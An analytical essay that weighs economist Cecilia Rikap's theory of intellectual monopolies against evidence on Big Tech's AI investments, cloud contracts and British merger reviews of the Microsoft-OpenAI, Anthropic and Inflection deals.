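# Cecilia Rikap on antitrust and competition policy for AI

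## Rikap's starting point: the intellectual monopoly

Cecilia Rikap is an economist at University College London who studies how large companies profit from knowledge that many other people and organisations help produce. Her main cases are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and much of her recent work concerns artificial intelligence. She thinks that competition authorities, which mostly examine market shares and changes of ownership, misjudge where these three companies' power comes from. Her own work examines who ends up holding the knowledge and data, and who then has to pay for access.

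According to the author note for *The Rulers*, her latest book, she is Associate Professor in Economics and Head of Research at the university's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose. She also holds a research post at CONICET, Argentina's national research council. When she wrote *Enclosing the internet*, an earlier article on cloud computing, she taught international political economy at City, University of London. Her book *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021) set out the theory of the intellectual monopoly.

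Three works from 2024 apply the theory to AI. *Breaking Up Google*, an essay in the magazine Phenomenal World, deals directly with antitrust. *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, a report for the think tank Common Wealth, covers investment and cloud computing. *Varieties of corporate innovation systems*, a journal article, compares how Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft produce and appropriate AI. *The Rulers*, a book Verso published in 2026, is the fullest statement. It draws on 112 interviews at the world's largest firms and on data about venture capital, acquisitions, open source, AI conferences and patents.

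### Antitrust and its test of harm

Antitrust is the American name for what most other countries call competition law. It forbids cartels, in which rivals agree to fix prices or divide up customers. A company may lawfully come to dominate a market by selling a better product, but it may not use that position to shut rivals out. Merger control allows an authority to review a deal before or after it happens, and to block it or attach conditions.

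In each area, the authorities need a way to tell harm from ordinary business. Since the late 1970s, American enforcers have mostly used the consumer-welfare standard, which treats a merger or practice as harmful if it leaves consumers worse off. Quality and choice count in principle, but price is easier to measure and has tended to dominate. Rikap argues in the Phenomenal World essay that this made it almost impossible to stop a merger. As an example, she cites the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two American antitrust agencies, which approved the Exxon-Mobil merger in 1999 even though it predicted that concentration would rise.

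A year earlier, in *Capitalism as Usual?* (2023), Rikap had pointed to two gaps in the standard. Large drug companies sell mainly to governments, so consumers do not pay their higher prices directly. Big technology companies often charge users nothing, or less than offline alternatives do, and take data and attention in exchange. An authority that looks for a price rise will not find one in either case.

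The New Brandeis movement is a group of American antitrust lawyers who want a wider test. It is named after Louis Brandeis, an early twentieth-century Supreme Court justice who distrusted corporate size. Its members ask how market power affects workers, suppliers and innovators as well as buyers, and they believe that concentrated economic power leads to concentrated political power. President Biden put one of them, Lina Khan, in charge of the Federal Trade Commission. The Nation (2026) lists cases that the Biden administration pursued against large technology companies, including one against Meta for buying young competitors and one against Amazon for squeezing independent sellers on its site. Rikap also credits the movement with the August 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, although the Justice Department had begun that case in 2020, before Biden took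 office.

Rikap agrees with much of this. She too rejects the price test, and she describes lobbying as one way the largest companies protect their position. Her interest in businesses that depend on a dominant company also has a parallel in the movement. According to Washington Monthly's (2025) summary of *The Age of Extraction*, Tim Wu, a law professor close to the movement, argues that platforms take ever more value from smaller businesses through fees and pricing.

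Unlike the movement, she does not see competition as the cure. Antitrust agencies generally assume that a market with more rivals will work better, and in Britain and Argentina they are called competition authorities. Rikap thinks Google's search engine is a natural monopoly, meaning one firm can serve the market more efficiently than two, and that it rests on an intellectual monopoly. New rivals, or the companies created by breaking up Google, could still collect knowledge from the same universities and start-ups on the same terms.

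### What makes a monopoly intellectual

In the Common Wealth report, Rikap defines an intellectual monopoly as a company that builds up much of its capital by taking knowledge and data that many others helped to produce, or produced without it, and making them its own intangible assets, which are valuable things without physical form, such as patents, software and databases. The definition requires that many take part in the production, that a few keep a disproportionate share of the profit, and that this continues over time. A company that invented everything in its own laboratory would not easily fit the definition, even if it became very rich.

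The income from such a position is an intellectual rent. Economists use "rent" for a payment that reflects control of something scarce, as when a tenant pays for a good location. Rikap's clearest case is software sold through the cloud. Serving one more customer costs the seller almost nothing, so she attributes most of the price to the code's secrecy.

Rikap credits the term to the Italian economist Ugo Pagano, who wrote about "intellectual monopoly capitalism" in 2014. Cédric Durand and William Milberg then used the idea to explain global value chains, the international networks of suppliers behind products such as phones. The leading company in a chain may own few of the factories, but it profits because it alone knows how to fit the parts together. Rikap extends the idea from manufacturing to research, where universities and start-ups do separate pieces of the work and a large technology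 company combines them.

An intellectual monopoly rests on control of knowledge, which makes it different from a large market share. A share measures a company's sales against those of its rivals in one market, and it can rest on something other than knowledge, such as an oil field. Knowledge goes into every kind of production, and any number of people can use it at once, wherever they are, so a company that controls enough of it can carry its advantage from one industry into another. Rikap reports that Windows runs on 77.3 per cent of the world's desktop computers and that Office 365 has 48 per cent of office software, and she calls this kind of gatekeeping "only the tip of the iceberg".

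An intellectual monopoly also differs from a patent. A patent gives exclusive rights over one invention for a limited time, and in return the owner has to publish how the invention works. Intellectual monopolies hold thousands of patents, but also rely on data and algorithms they never publish. In a fast-moving field, Rikap says, a patented technique may be obsolete by the time a competitor can read about it. The strongest companies can even bear the consequences of infringing other companies' patents. She cites Apple's use of technology patented by the chip designer Qualcomm.

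Rikap claims that the leading companies have found ways to keep renewing the extra profit they earn from innovation. In the usual account, that profit is temporary. A company that finds a better product or process earns it only until rivals copy or overtake it, and most economists consider this temporary gain fair in exchange for progress.

In Rikap's account, the renewal of an intellectual monopoly depends on data. A company with exclusive access to large and varied data can train better algorithms. It rents these out through the cloud as a black box, so customers can use the software but cannot study the code and learn from it. Their use generates more data, which improves the algorithms, so unlike ordinary machines they "appreciate instead of depreciating when used", as Rikap writes. Customers therefore strengthen the company while paying for its service.

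That last step is weaker than she makes it sound. A trained model improves with use only if its owner collects the new data and trains it again, and a contract with a business customer may rule that out. The advantage also lasts only while more data makes the model noticeably better. If the gains taper off, a smaller company with enough data could catch up.

Rikap calls the intellectual monopoly a "proactive rentier", one that collects rents but must keep spending on research to stay ahead. She ranks Microsoft fourth in the world for business spending on research and development. She still expects slower growth for the economy as a whole, because other firms cannot build on techniques that one company keeps to itself. She also thought that the leading companies were hoarding money. Microsoft's cash and short-term investments came to 95 per cent of its revenue in 2020 and 78 per cent in 2021.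 That point has dated quickly. In October 2026 Critical Takes, a website on corporate power, was warning of a vast and wasteful investment bubble in the sector, which is close to the opposite complaint. Rikap's argument that techniques fail to spread does not depend on the cash figures, but it is harder to test.

### Papers and patents

Rikap's best-known evidence compares a company's scientific papers, which name everyone who took part in the research, with its patents, which name the owners. If outsiders appear on most of the papers but almost none of the patents, she infers that many produce the knowledge and one company keeps it. Rikap and Bengt-Åke Lundvall, an economist of innovation at Aalborg University, had already used this comparison for Google, Amazon and Microsoft in *Big Tech, knowledge predation and the implications for development* (2020).

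According to the 2024 essay, Google has published thousands of articles on AI, more than 80 per cent of them with at least one co-author from outside the company, but only 0.3 per cent of its patents have a co-owner.

She sets out the calculation in more detail for Microsoft, using papers and patents from 2012 to 2021. Microsoft staff published 15,170 papers, of which 13,343 had outside co-authors. The company held 35,233 patents and shared the ownership of 518. Dividing the first proportion by the second gives what Rikap calls a knowledge appropriation indicator:

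(13,343 ÷ 15,170) ÷ (518 ÷ 35,233) ≈ 0.880 ÷ 0.0147 ≈ 59.8

Microsoft's papers were thus about sixty times as likely as its patents to include an outside name. An article from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, gives a range for all three companies that is inconsistent with the Microsoft count.

| Company | Papers with an outside co-author | Patents with a co-owner | Source |
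|---|---|---|---|
| Google | over 80% (AI papers) | 0.3% | Phenomenal World |
| Microsoft, 2012–2021 | 88% | 1.5% (printed as 1%) | Rikap |
| Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft | 80–90% | 0.1–0.3% | Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung |

Different years or different sets of patents might explain the gap. Shared ownership is rare by any of these counts, so the general finding holds. The indicator is much less stable, since it would be almost 300 instead of 60 if Microsoft shared 0.3 per cent of its patents. That is a good reason not to rely on the exact number.

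The comparison does show that organisations that work with these companies seldom get a share in their patents. Microsoft's staff wrote papers with people from 4,516 other organisations, and wrote ten or more with 473 of them. The University of Washington co-owned two patents with Microsoft, more than any other university.

Rikap's comparison of papers with patents does not establish that the patents came out of the joint research. Many papers contain nothing patentable, and many patents protect engineering that a company's own staff did alone. The mismatch is greater for Google, because Rikap compares its AI papers with its patents in every field. To show appropriation directly, a researcher would have to trace particular papers to particular patents and check whether the outside authors had been left out. It would also help to know how often other large patent holders share ownership, which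 neither essay reports, because companies in general may avoid joint ownership to keep licensing simple.

Patents are also an incomplete measure of what a company knows. Axios' *Google dominates AI patent applications* (2025) reports that Google had overtaken IBM in patents related to generative AI, but adds that filings are not a direct proxy for innovation. If the most valuable knowledge is secret, as Rikap believes, patent counts will miss much of the capture she wants to measure.

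Rikap overstates her case when she writes that not even Google's direct collaborators can profit. Her own Common Wealth report describes senior academics who keep their university posts while large technology companies pay them very well for part-time work. Co-authors may also gain reputation or the use of computing that their universities could not afford. These benefits go mostly to individuals, though, and a university that paid for years of training may see little of them.

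The public gains something too. *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, cites the thousands of papers, free software frameworks and datasets that the large companies release. Its strongest example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins. The company then gave the predictions away. Rikap replies that Google's papers rarely disclose the models, and that companies choose what to release with their own position in mind. That may well be true of software that ties developers to a company's products, but it is a poor description of AlphaFold's protein structures, which any biologist can use without paying Google.

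### The reception of *The Rulers*

Reviewers have mostly welcomed the book. In *Big Tech and the rise of intellectual monopolies*, Tim Christiaens says it fills a crucial gap, because most recent books on the subject deal with technology companies' power over workers, consumers or governments, while Rikap explains their power over other businesses. Christiaens contrasts these companies with the older kind of corporation, which tried to own every stage of its supply chain. In *Knowledge predators* (2026), the editor of Critical Takes calls the book deeply researched and readable, and raises no objections. The website had published an article by Rikap the year before, so the editor is a sympathetic reader.

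*The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy*, a review in the socialist magazine Jacobin, describes the book as exhaustive and highly original. It also quotes Rikap's most disputable claim, that the three companies are "capable of controlling nearly every organization and nation" that relies on AI and other digital technologies. The reviewer calls this claim bold, more as praise than as criticism. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have around 65 per cent of the public cloud market, which shows that many organisations buy from them and might struggle to leave. Control is a stronger claim, and it needs evidence that the companies can decide what their customers do.

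## Control without ownership: investment, computing and data

Rikap claims that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control organisations they do not own. Her Common Wealth report calls this "control beyond ownership", meaning that a company can steer and profit from what another organisation does without owning that organisation or holding a majority of its shares.

Rikap thinks the cloud giants control the start-ups and software firms that build on their services without owning them. Her simplest comparison is franchising. The owner of a franchised hotel runs a separate business and bears its losses, but the franchisor owns the brand, the designs and the way of working, sets the price for using them, and takes a share of the hotel's gross revenue. The leading company in an international supply chain can likewise tell its suppliers what to make.

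One company controls another when it makes decisions for it, as a franchisor can by setting a restaurant's menu. Dependence alone does not give a company that control. A bakery would close without electricity, but the electricity company has no say in what it bakes. Bargaining power is also different from control, because it gets one side a better price while both sides still make their own decisions. Rikap often infers control from evidence of dependence, so each channel she describes needs evidence that the larger company actually makes decisions for the smaller one.

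### Investment in start-ups

Corporate venture capital is minority investment in start-ups by an operating company rather than by an investment fund. Rikap argues that it gives a technology company an early look at new work, direct contact with the founders and a chance to influence their research. In an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, she adds that these deals often escape scrutiny by competition authorities, because a young company may sell nothing yet, or may sell something that complements the investor's products instead of competing with them.

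Rikap reports that the three companies invested two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, or about $18 billion. Microsoft's $10 billion commitment to OpenAI would make up more than half of that. Microsoft had not paid all of it by then, so the total seems to include money promised but not yet paid. It may also include other investors' money. Inflection, for example, raised $1.3 billion that year from seven investors, including Microsoft. It would be safer to describe the $18 billion as the value of deals the three companies joined than as money they invested. Investments have since grown much larger. In February 2026, Amazon alone announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI.

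Rikap's own study uses Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and their investors. She listed the top five investors in every AI company that had received funding between 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, and February 2024. She then drew a network of the 150 investors that most often appeared together, linking two investors if they had backed the same companies. An algorithm sorted the network into clusters.

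Google ranked third by number of companies funded, behind Techstars and Y Combinator, which both specialise in very young start-ups. Microsoft ranked tenth. Every cluster outside healthcare contained at least one large technology company, and Rikap concludes that these companies control most of the AI start-up world.

The study does not support that conclusion. A link in the network means that two investors put money into the same company. It does not show how much they invested, whether they got a board seat, or whether the start-up ever changed its plans for them. Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, made a similar count in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026), also using Crunchbase, for July 2019 to December 2025. He lists 136 AI companies for Google's parent Alphabet, 120 for Samsung and 46 for Amazon. If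 such counts measured control, Samsung would have far more than Amazon. The counts are also unreliable, since Barnett gives Microsoft 25 companies in a table and about 96 in his text.

### Cloud services and credits

The cloud provides better evidence of control. Rikap describes the rules for AWS Marketplace, the online shop where other companies sell software and data that run on Amazon's cloud. Amazon sets rules for sellers' prices, caps yearly increases, and takes one to three months to review each change. This puts sellers in much the same position as franchisees, because they can't raise their own prices without permission.

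The extent of this control is less clear. Rikap counted 6,783 registered partners in January 2023, including Hitachi and IBM, and thinks most of them depend on the large technology companies for all their sales. A listing on Amazon's marketplace does not show this dependence, because a listed company may also sell directly or through other clouds.

She also gives the marketplace's fee as 30 per cent. Amazon's standard rates have been lower since January 2024, at 3 per cent for most software sold as a service and 20 per cent for software that customers install on rented servers. Her figure of 65 per cent for the three companies' share of the cloud market is more accurate. It is the sum of roughly 32 per cent for Amazon, 22 for Microsoft and 11 for Google in 2023. Synergy Research Group, which tracks this spending, estimated their combined share at about 63 per cent in mid-2025.

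Cloud credits are prepaid computing that a customer can use only on the cloud that issued them. Rikap sees them as venture capital with a fixed purpose, because they lead a new company to build on one provider's services, where it will probably stay and later sell its own product. Universities also get credits. In 2018 Amazon gave 387 research credits to 216 organisations, including 49 to the University of California and 32 to Harvard.

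When an investor pays partly in credits, some of the investment comes back as revenue. Here is an example with invented figures. A cloud company invests $1,000 million in a start-up, of which $400 million is cash and $600 million is credits. The start-up uses all the credits and spends $200 million of the cash on the same cloud. The cloud company has now supplied $800 million of computing. If supplying it costs 40 per cent of the list price, the investor's real outlay is:

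400 (cash paid) − 200 (cash returned) + 320 (cost of the computing) = $520 million

The investor has received shares priced at $1,000 million for about half that amount, and it can also report a large new customer. The saving depends on spare capacity. If the data centres are full, the same computing could have been sold to other customers for $800 million, so the investment costs the full $1,000 million. Rikap writes that credits cost the cloud companies very little, which is true for a small research project but much less so for a leading AI developer when computing is scarce.

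*OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (陆, 2026), reports that by June 2026 Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it promised. In the year to that date, Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from its agreements with OpenAI. Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years. Both the $24.1 billion and Anthropic's promised spending are revenue, not profit, and the cloud companies have to build data centres to earn it.

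### Data, researchers and open source

Rikap complains that data moves mostly in one direction. Google trained GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, on data from a European public forecasting centre. Microsoft bought GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for $7.5 billion in 2018 and used the public code there to train its coding assistant. She would require companies that use public data to open their own data for public research. Both cases are evidence of appropriation, but the weather centre still decides what to measure.

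Her evidence on researchers comes closer to showing that big technology companies steer AI research. In a sample of papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 2012 and 2020, around 100 universities and public research organisations had staff who also worked for Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft. Google and Microsoft were also the most important go-betweens in the network of organisations that publish together. Rikap infers that they can set the direction of the whole field, including for researchers who never work with them.

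She also points to NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, where Google had nine of the 39 members of the organising committee. She thinks such seats let companies decide which papers are accepted. But nine seats are less than a quarter of the committee, and outside reviewers do most of the judging. Researchers may also follow Google because its methods work. Telling the two explanations apart would require finding promising topics that academics dropped after the companies lost interest.

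Open-source software is code that anyone can use and change. Rikap argues that the largest companies release it to get free improvements and to make their own tools the standard. In 2018, more than half of the contributors to Microsoft's code editor did not work for Microsoft. Google gave away Android, its phone operating system, and then charged developers for sales in its app store. Meta released its Llama language models but required any company with more than 700 million active users to get a separate licence. Because Meta has no cloud to rent out, the large cloud companies also earn money when customers run Llama on their servers.

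Android fits the franchise comparison well because Google kept the app store, but Llama fits it poorly. Once Meta had published the model, others could run it on their own machines and build rivals from it. Barnett notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 chatbot partly from Llama and Alibaba's open Qwen models.

Rikap connects these channels through "weaponized interdependence", a term from international relations. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman used it in 2019 to describe how a state uses its companies' central place in a global network to put pressure on other countries. Rikap thinks the companies can do this for themselves. If everyone's research, software and sales pass through a few clouds, the clouds' owners can plan the network and coerce its members. Her essay shows that these companies are central, but to show coercion she would also need to identify a threat,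 or a customer who gave way because of one. The closest example she gives is Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Rikap calls OpenAI a "satellite" of Microsoft. On her account, this relationship began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and got privileged access to OpenAI's language models and a chance to steer its work. She says Microsoft later pushed OpenAI to stop developing more advanced models and build a product on the model it already had, which became ChatGPT. Microsoft had the technology months before the public did and put it into its own software ahead of rivals. If Microsoft did push OpenAI in this way, it had control in the full sense, because it decided what OpenAI would make. The claim about the push would need confirmation from people or documents inside the two companies.

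Rikap also takes the events of November 2023 as proof that Microsoft was in charge of OpenAI. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on the 17th. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and by the 22nd he was back at OpenAI. But Microsoft had no vote on the board and could not prevent the firing. Its offer to hire OpenAI's staff gave it very strong bargaining power, which may have been enough to decide the outcome.

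Rikap writes that Microsoft owned 49 per cent of OpenAI. At the time, Microsoft held a right to part of OpenAI's profits rather than ordinary shares. It became an ordinary shareholder, with about 27 per cent, when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Microsoft also receives 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

The contract has loosened in stages since Rikap wrote.

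| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Microsoft stops being OpenAI's only cloud provider but keeps a right of first refusal, so OpenAI has to offer it the work before turning to another cloud |
| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up that right, and OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |
| April 2026 | OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to its technology becomes non-exclusive |

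Under the April terms (Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 and its share of revenue until 2030, now capped at a fixed total. OpenAI's products must appear first on Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. This last term gives Microsoft a small but real say over what OpenAI does, while the others mainly settle money and access.

OpenAI has meanwhile found other suppliers, making agreements with Oracle in 2024 and with Google and CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, in 2025. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, warned in 2025 that such newcomers offer less independence than they seem to, because CoreWeave relied almost entirely on customers like Microsoft.

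Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. The $24.1 billion was about 70 per cent of its estimated AI revenue for the year. In the following quarter OpenAI brought in another $10 billion, nearly 11 per cent of everything Microsoft earned, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Microsoft has begun to reduce this risk by releasing seven models of its own in June 2026, for work such as coding and speech. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, describes the new contract as leaving Microsoft free to compete with OpenAI directly. "Satellite" was a defensible word in 2023, but it no longer fits because the two companies depend on each other and both are preparing to reduce that dependence.

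### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic is a harder test of Rikap's argument, because its backers include all three cloud giants but none of them has ever owned it. It went public in November 2026.

The cloud companies have little formal power over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. A company run by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board. Amazon was due to own 14.7 per cent of the shares and Google 13.7 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

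The commercial ties are much tighter. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it doesn't use the computing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. About 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic states in the filing that the three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

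Anthropic therefore still depends largely on outside suppliers, though on several of them. Having several matters, because a company that can move work from Amazon to Google is harder to pressure. Anthropic also buys computing from SpaceX, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that it plans data centres of its own. Rikap's Common Wealth report says that larger customers can gain bargaining power by using several clouds, at a higher cost, but that start-ups cannot. OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups when she wrote and are now among the larger customers. Her account remains more plausible for the thousands of small companies whose business matters little to any cloud provider.

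### Barnett's objection

Barnett thinks that the partnerships have made the market more competitive. Developers are good at building models, and the large platforms have money and data centres, so each side can specialise. OpenAI needed billions of dollars before it had a working business, more than ordinary venture capital funds might have risked. With Microsoft's help it overtook Google, which had invented much of the underlying technology. In December 2025 ChatGPT had about 75 per cent of the American chatbot market and Google's Gemini about 6 per cent. Barnett argues that anyone who calls the partnership harmful has to show how else an independent developer could have entered the market as quickly.

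He also sees no sign that Microsoft gained an exclusive hold on OpenAI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI's competitors, including Mistral and Inflection, while OpenAI supplied ChatGPT to Apple and undercut Microsoft's prices for business customers. Any large platform could make a similar deal with another developer. The platforms may come to depend on the developers, whose expertise is scarce.

Barnett's point about financing is strong, and Rikap's answer is public funding, which did not exist on that scale. Barnett is less convincing on exclusivity. He writes that OpenAI licensed its models to Microsoft on a non-exclusive basis, but Microsoft announced in April 2026 that its licence would become non-exclusive. Until then, OpenAI could not sell all its products on rival clouds. It was free to supply Apple, but it was still tied to Microsoft in the cloud business, where Microsoft competes with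 Amazon and Google.

Rikap could also accept most of Barnett's facts. According to her essay, Microsoft backs several developers so that they compete with each other and specialise, without becoming rivals of Microsoft itself. Whichever developer wins will need computing, so cloud owners can make steady profits even while developers compete. Barnett regards the division of those profits as a business matter of no concern to antitrust, but for Rikap it is the main question.

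Anthropic's listing counts against Rikap on that question. Amazon and Google were projected to hold about 28.4 per cent of the company between them, and the rest was due to go to founders, staff and other investors, including Microsoft.

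## Merger review of AI partnerships in Britain, the EU and the United States

Competition authorities can review a deal under merger control only if the law treats it as a merger. Buying a whole company clearly counts, but the cloud giants' AI partnerships are harder to classify. Rikap thinks authorities have missed most of the control these partnerships give the cloud giants.

Rikap doesn't always distinguish between an authority failing to notice a deal, noticing it but having no power to review it, and reviewing it but finding no harm. Each would call for a different reform, and finding no harm may not be a failure.

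### Rikap's proposals

In her June 2024 essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Rikap writes that authorities have concentrated on mergers between companies in the same market. She wants them to also look at purchases that take a company into a new line of business, where the buyer may be after technology or staff. Her example is Nuance, a medical transcription company that Microsoft agreed to buy in 2021 for $19.7 billion. Microsoft had no comparable product, and it now sells Nuance's software through its cloud.

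The European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did review the purchase of Nuance, and both cleared it without conditions. Merger law has long covered deals between companies that don't compete, although authorities challenge them less often. If the two authorities were wrong to clear the purchase, it was because they misjudged the harm it would do.

Rikap also accuses Microsoft of investing in OpenAI's competitors partly to discourage antitrust scrutiny. But the CMA opened a separate inquiry into one of those investments, in the French developer Mistral. Her argument is stronger for start-ups that have nothing to sell yet, because many merger laws apply only above a certain level of sales or market share.

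Rikap mainly proposes that agencies map who helps to produce knowledge and who ends up owning it, and consider how that ownership adds to a company's growth. They could then act before the company abuses its power. In her Common Wealth report, she adds that lawmakers passed recent AI laws without antitrust reform, and so missed the chance to regulate how large companies use corporate venture capital to steer start-ups.

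Neither text turns this into a legal rule. Rikap doesn't say how large an investment would have to be before an authority could review it, who would have to report it, what harm the authority would have to prove, or what it could then order. A map would also include far more than mergers, since Microsoft alone has thousands of research partners. The map could help an agency decide where to look, but the agency would still need a legal test before acting.

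### Levels of control in British law

British merger law recognises three levels of control over another company's policy, which means its strategy and its behaviour in the market.

| Level | What the larger company can do |
|---|---|
| Material influence | Affect the other company's policy, for example by blocking proposals |
| De facto control | Decide that policy in practice, without a majority of the votes |
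| Controlling interest | Decide it by outvoting everyone else |

A move from one level to a higher one counts as a new merger. The CMA must also show that the target's British sales exceed a threshold, or that the two companies together supply more than 25 per cent of some product or service. The CMA can refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation within four months of completion or of the date when the main facts became known, whichever is later.

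Material influence, an existing concept in British law, comes close to Rikap's "control beyond ownership" because it need not come from shares. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA reasoned in the Mistral case that an exclusive supply contract could give a company material influence over an AI developer if it locked the developer in.

The CMA was also looking for such deals. In April 2024 it reported more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chip designer Nvidia. It investigated five deals in all.

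| Deal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Material influence since 2019 but no later increase in the level of control, so no jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and Mistral | No material influence, so no jurisdiction |
| Google and Anthropic | No material influence, so no jurisdiction |
| Amazon and Anthropic | British sales and market share too small, so no jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Jurisdiction, but no harm to competition |

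### The Microsoft and OpenAI decision

The CMA opened its OpenAI inquiry in December 2023, after Microsoft helped Sam Altman return as chief executive. It wanted to know whether Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) draws on internal documents from both companies, which Rikap did not have.

Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI denied this at first, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of Microsoft using that position as leverage. By then OpenAI wanted looser terms, which gave it a reason to stress its dependence, but the CMA reached a similar view from its own reading of the documents.

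Much of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came from supplying its computing. Microsoft was the exclusive supplier, and the CMA found that it could use this to put significant pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI had trouble working with companies that used other clouds. Microsoft relaxed the terms in January 2025, but the CMA thought that supplying computing still gave it a high degree of influence.

Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's technology also mattered. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with another company, whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company used OpenAI's standard developer service to build its product instead. The CMA removed Microsoft's response from the published text, so it is uncertain why the collaboration failed, but the episode is closer to a partner giving way under pressure than anything in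 Rikap's essays. Barnett cites OpenAI's deal with Apple as a sign of independence, but according to the CMA, Microsoft "seems to have been content" with that deal.

The CMA also found clear limits to Microsoft's power. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, including more than $1 billion from the investment firm Thrive Capital, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks. It had launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers. Under the partnership, OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. This control is hard to reconcile with Rikap's account of Microsoft pushing OpenAI to delay more advanced models, and the published decision doesn't confirm her account.

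The CMA's decision also does not support Rikap's reading of Altman's dismissal and return. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the firing. Its job offers helped Altman, and he might not have returned without them, but OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition that threatened mass resignations. Microsoft gave its views on the new board only through Altman. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events".

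The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. The level of control had not changed, so there was no new merger to review, and the deadline for reviewing the 2019 investment had passed years before. The CMA therefore did not assess whether the partnership harmed competition, and it stressed that its decision did not mean there were no competition concerns.

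In 2019 the CMA did not think Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was worth investigating, because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing about the next round, and the CMA again declined to investigate because Microsoft's level of influence had not changed. A large company can gain influence over a start-up while the start-up is too small to interest regulators, and keep it after the start-up becomes important. This supports Rikap's point about early investment much better than the Nuance case does. A longer deadline for review would fix this, but it would leave thousands of ordinary investments open to challenge for years.

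The four-month deadline is already somewhat flexible. Weil reports that the CMA opened its inquiry into Google and Anthropic long after their 2023 deals were public. The CMA argued that the four months had not run out, relying on a private side letter first signed in 2022 and last revised in August 2024.

An inquiry can also lead companies to change a partnership without an order. Macfarlanes, another law firm, notes that Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms during the investigation, potentially in response to it. OpenAI's growing need for computing explains the changes at least as well. The changes weakened the case that Microsoft had de facto control of OpenAI, and the CMA relied on them in its decision.

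### The Inflection hiring deal

In March 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's team, including two of the three founders of the start-up, which made a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. Inflection remained a separate company. Rikap calls this an "acquihire", a term she takes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and writes that such deals avoid scrutiny and cost less than a takeover.

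Three months after her essay, the CMA decided that it could review the deal. The main question in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) is whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", which in British law means all or part of the activities of a business and need not be a company. The CMA reasoned that AI technology dates quickly, so the people who develop it are the core of the business. With the team and the licence, Microsoft could carry on Inflection's plans for consumer products. The CMA added that hiring a team with the right knowledge might be enough even without other assets.

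To review the Inflection deal, the CMA still had to show that Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25 per cent of a market. It counted ChatGPT as a Microsoft product because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, although the CMA could no longer review that influence in its own right. Including ChatGPT put the combined share of British visits to chatbot websites above 25 per cent, with Inflection contributing less than 5 percentage points.

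The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, had few users in Britain and had struggled to keep the ones it gained. Pi's selling point was emotional intelligence, which rivals did not see as a threat and could copy if customers came to value it. None of the business customers who had tried Inflection's model thought its features made it more attractive than established competitors' models.

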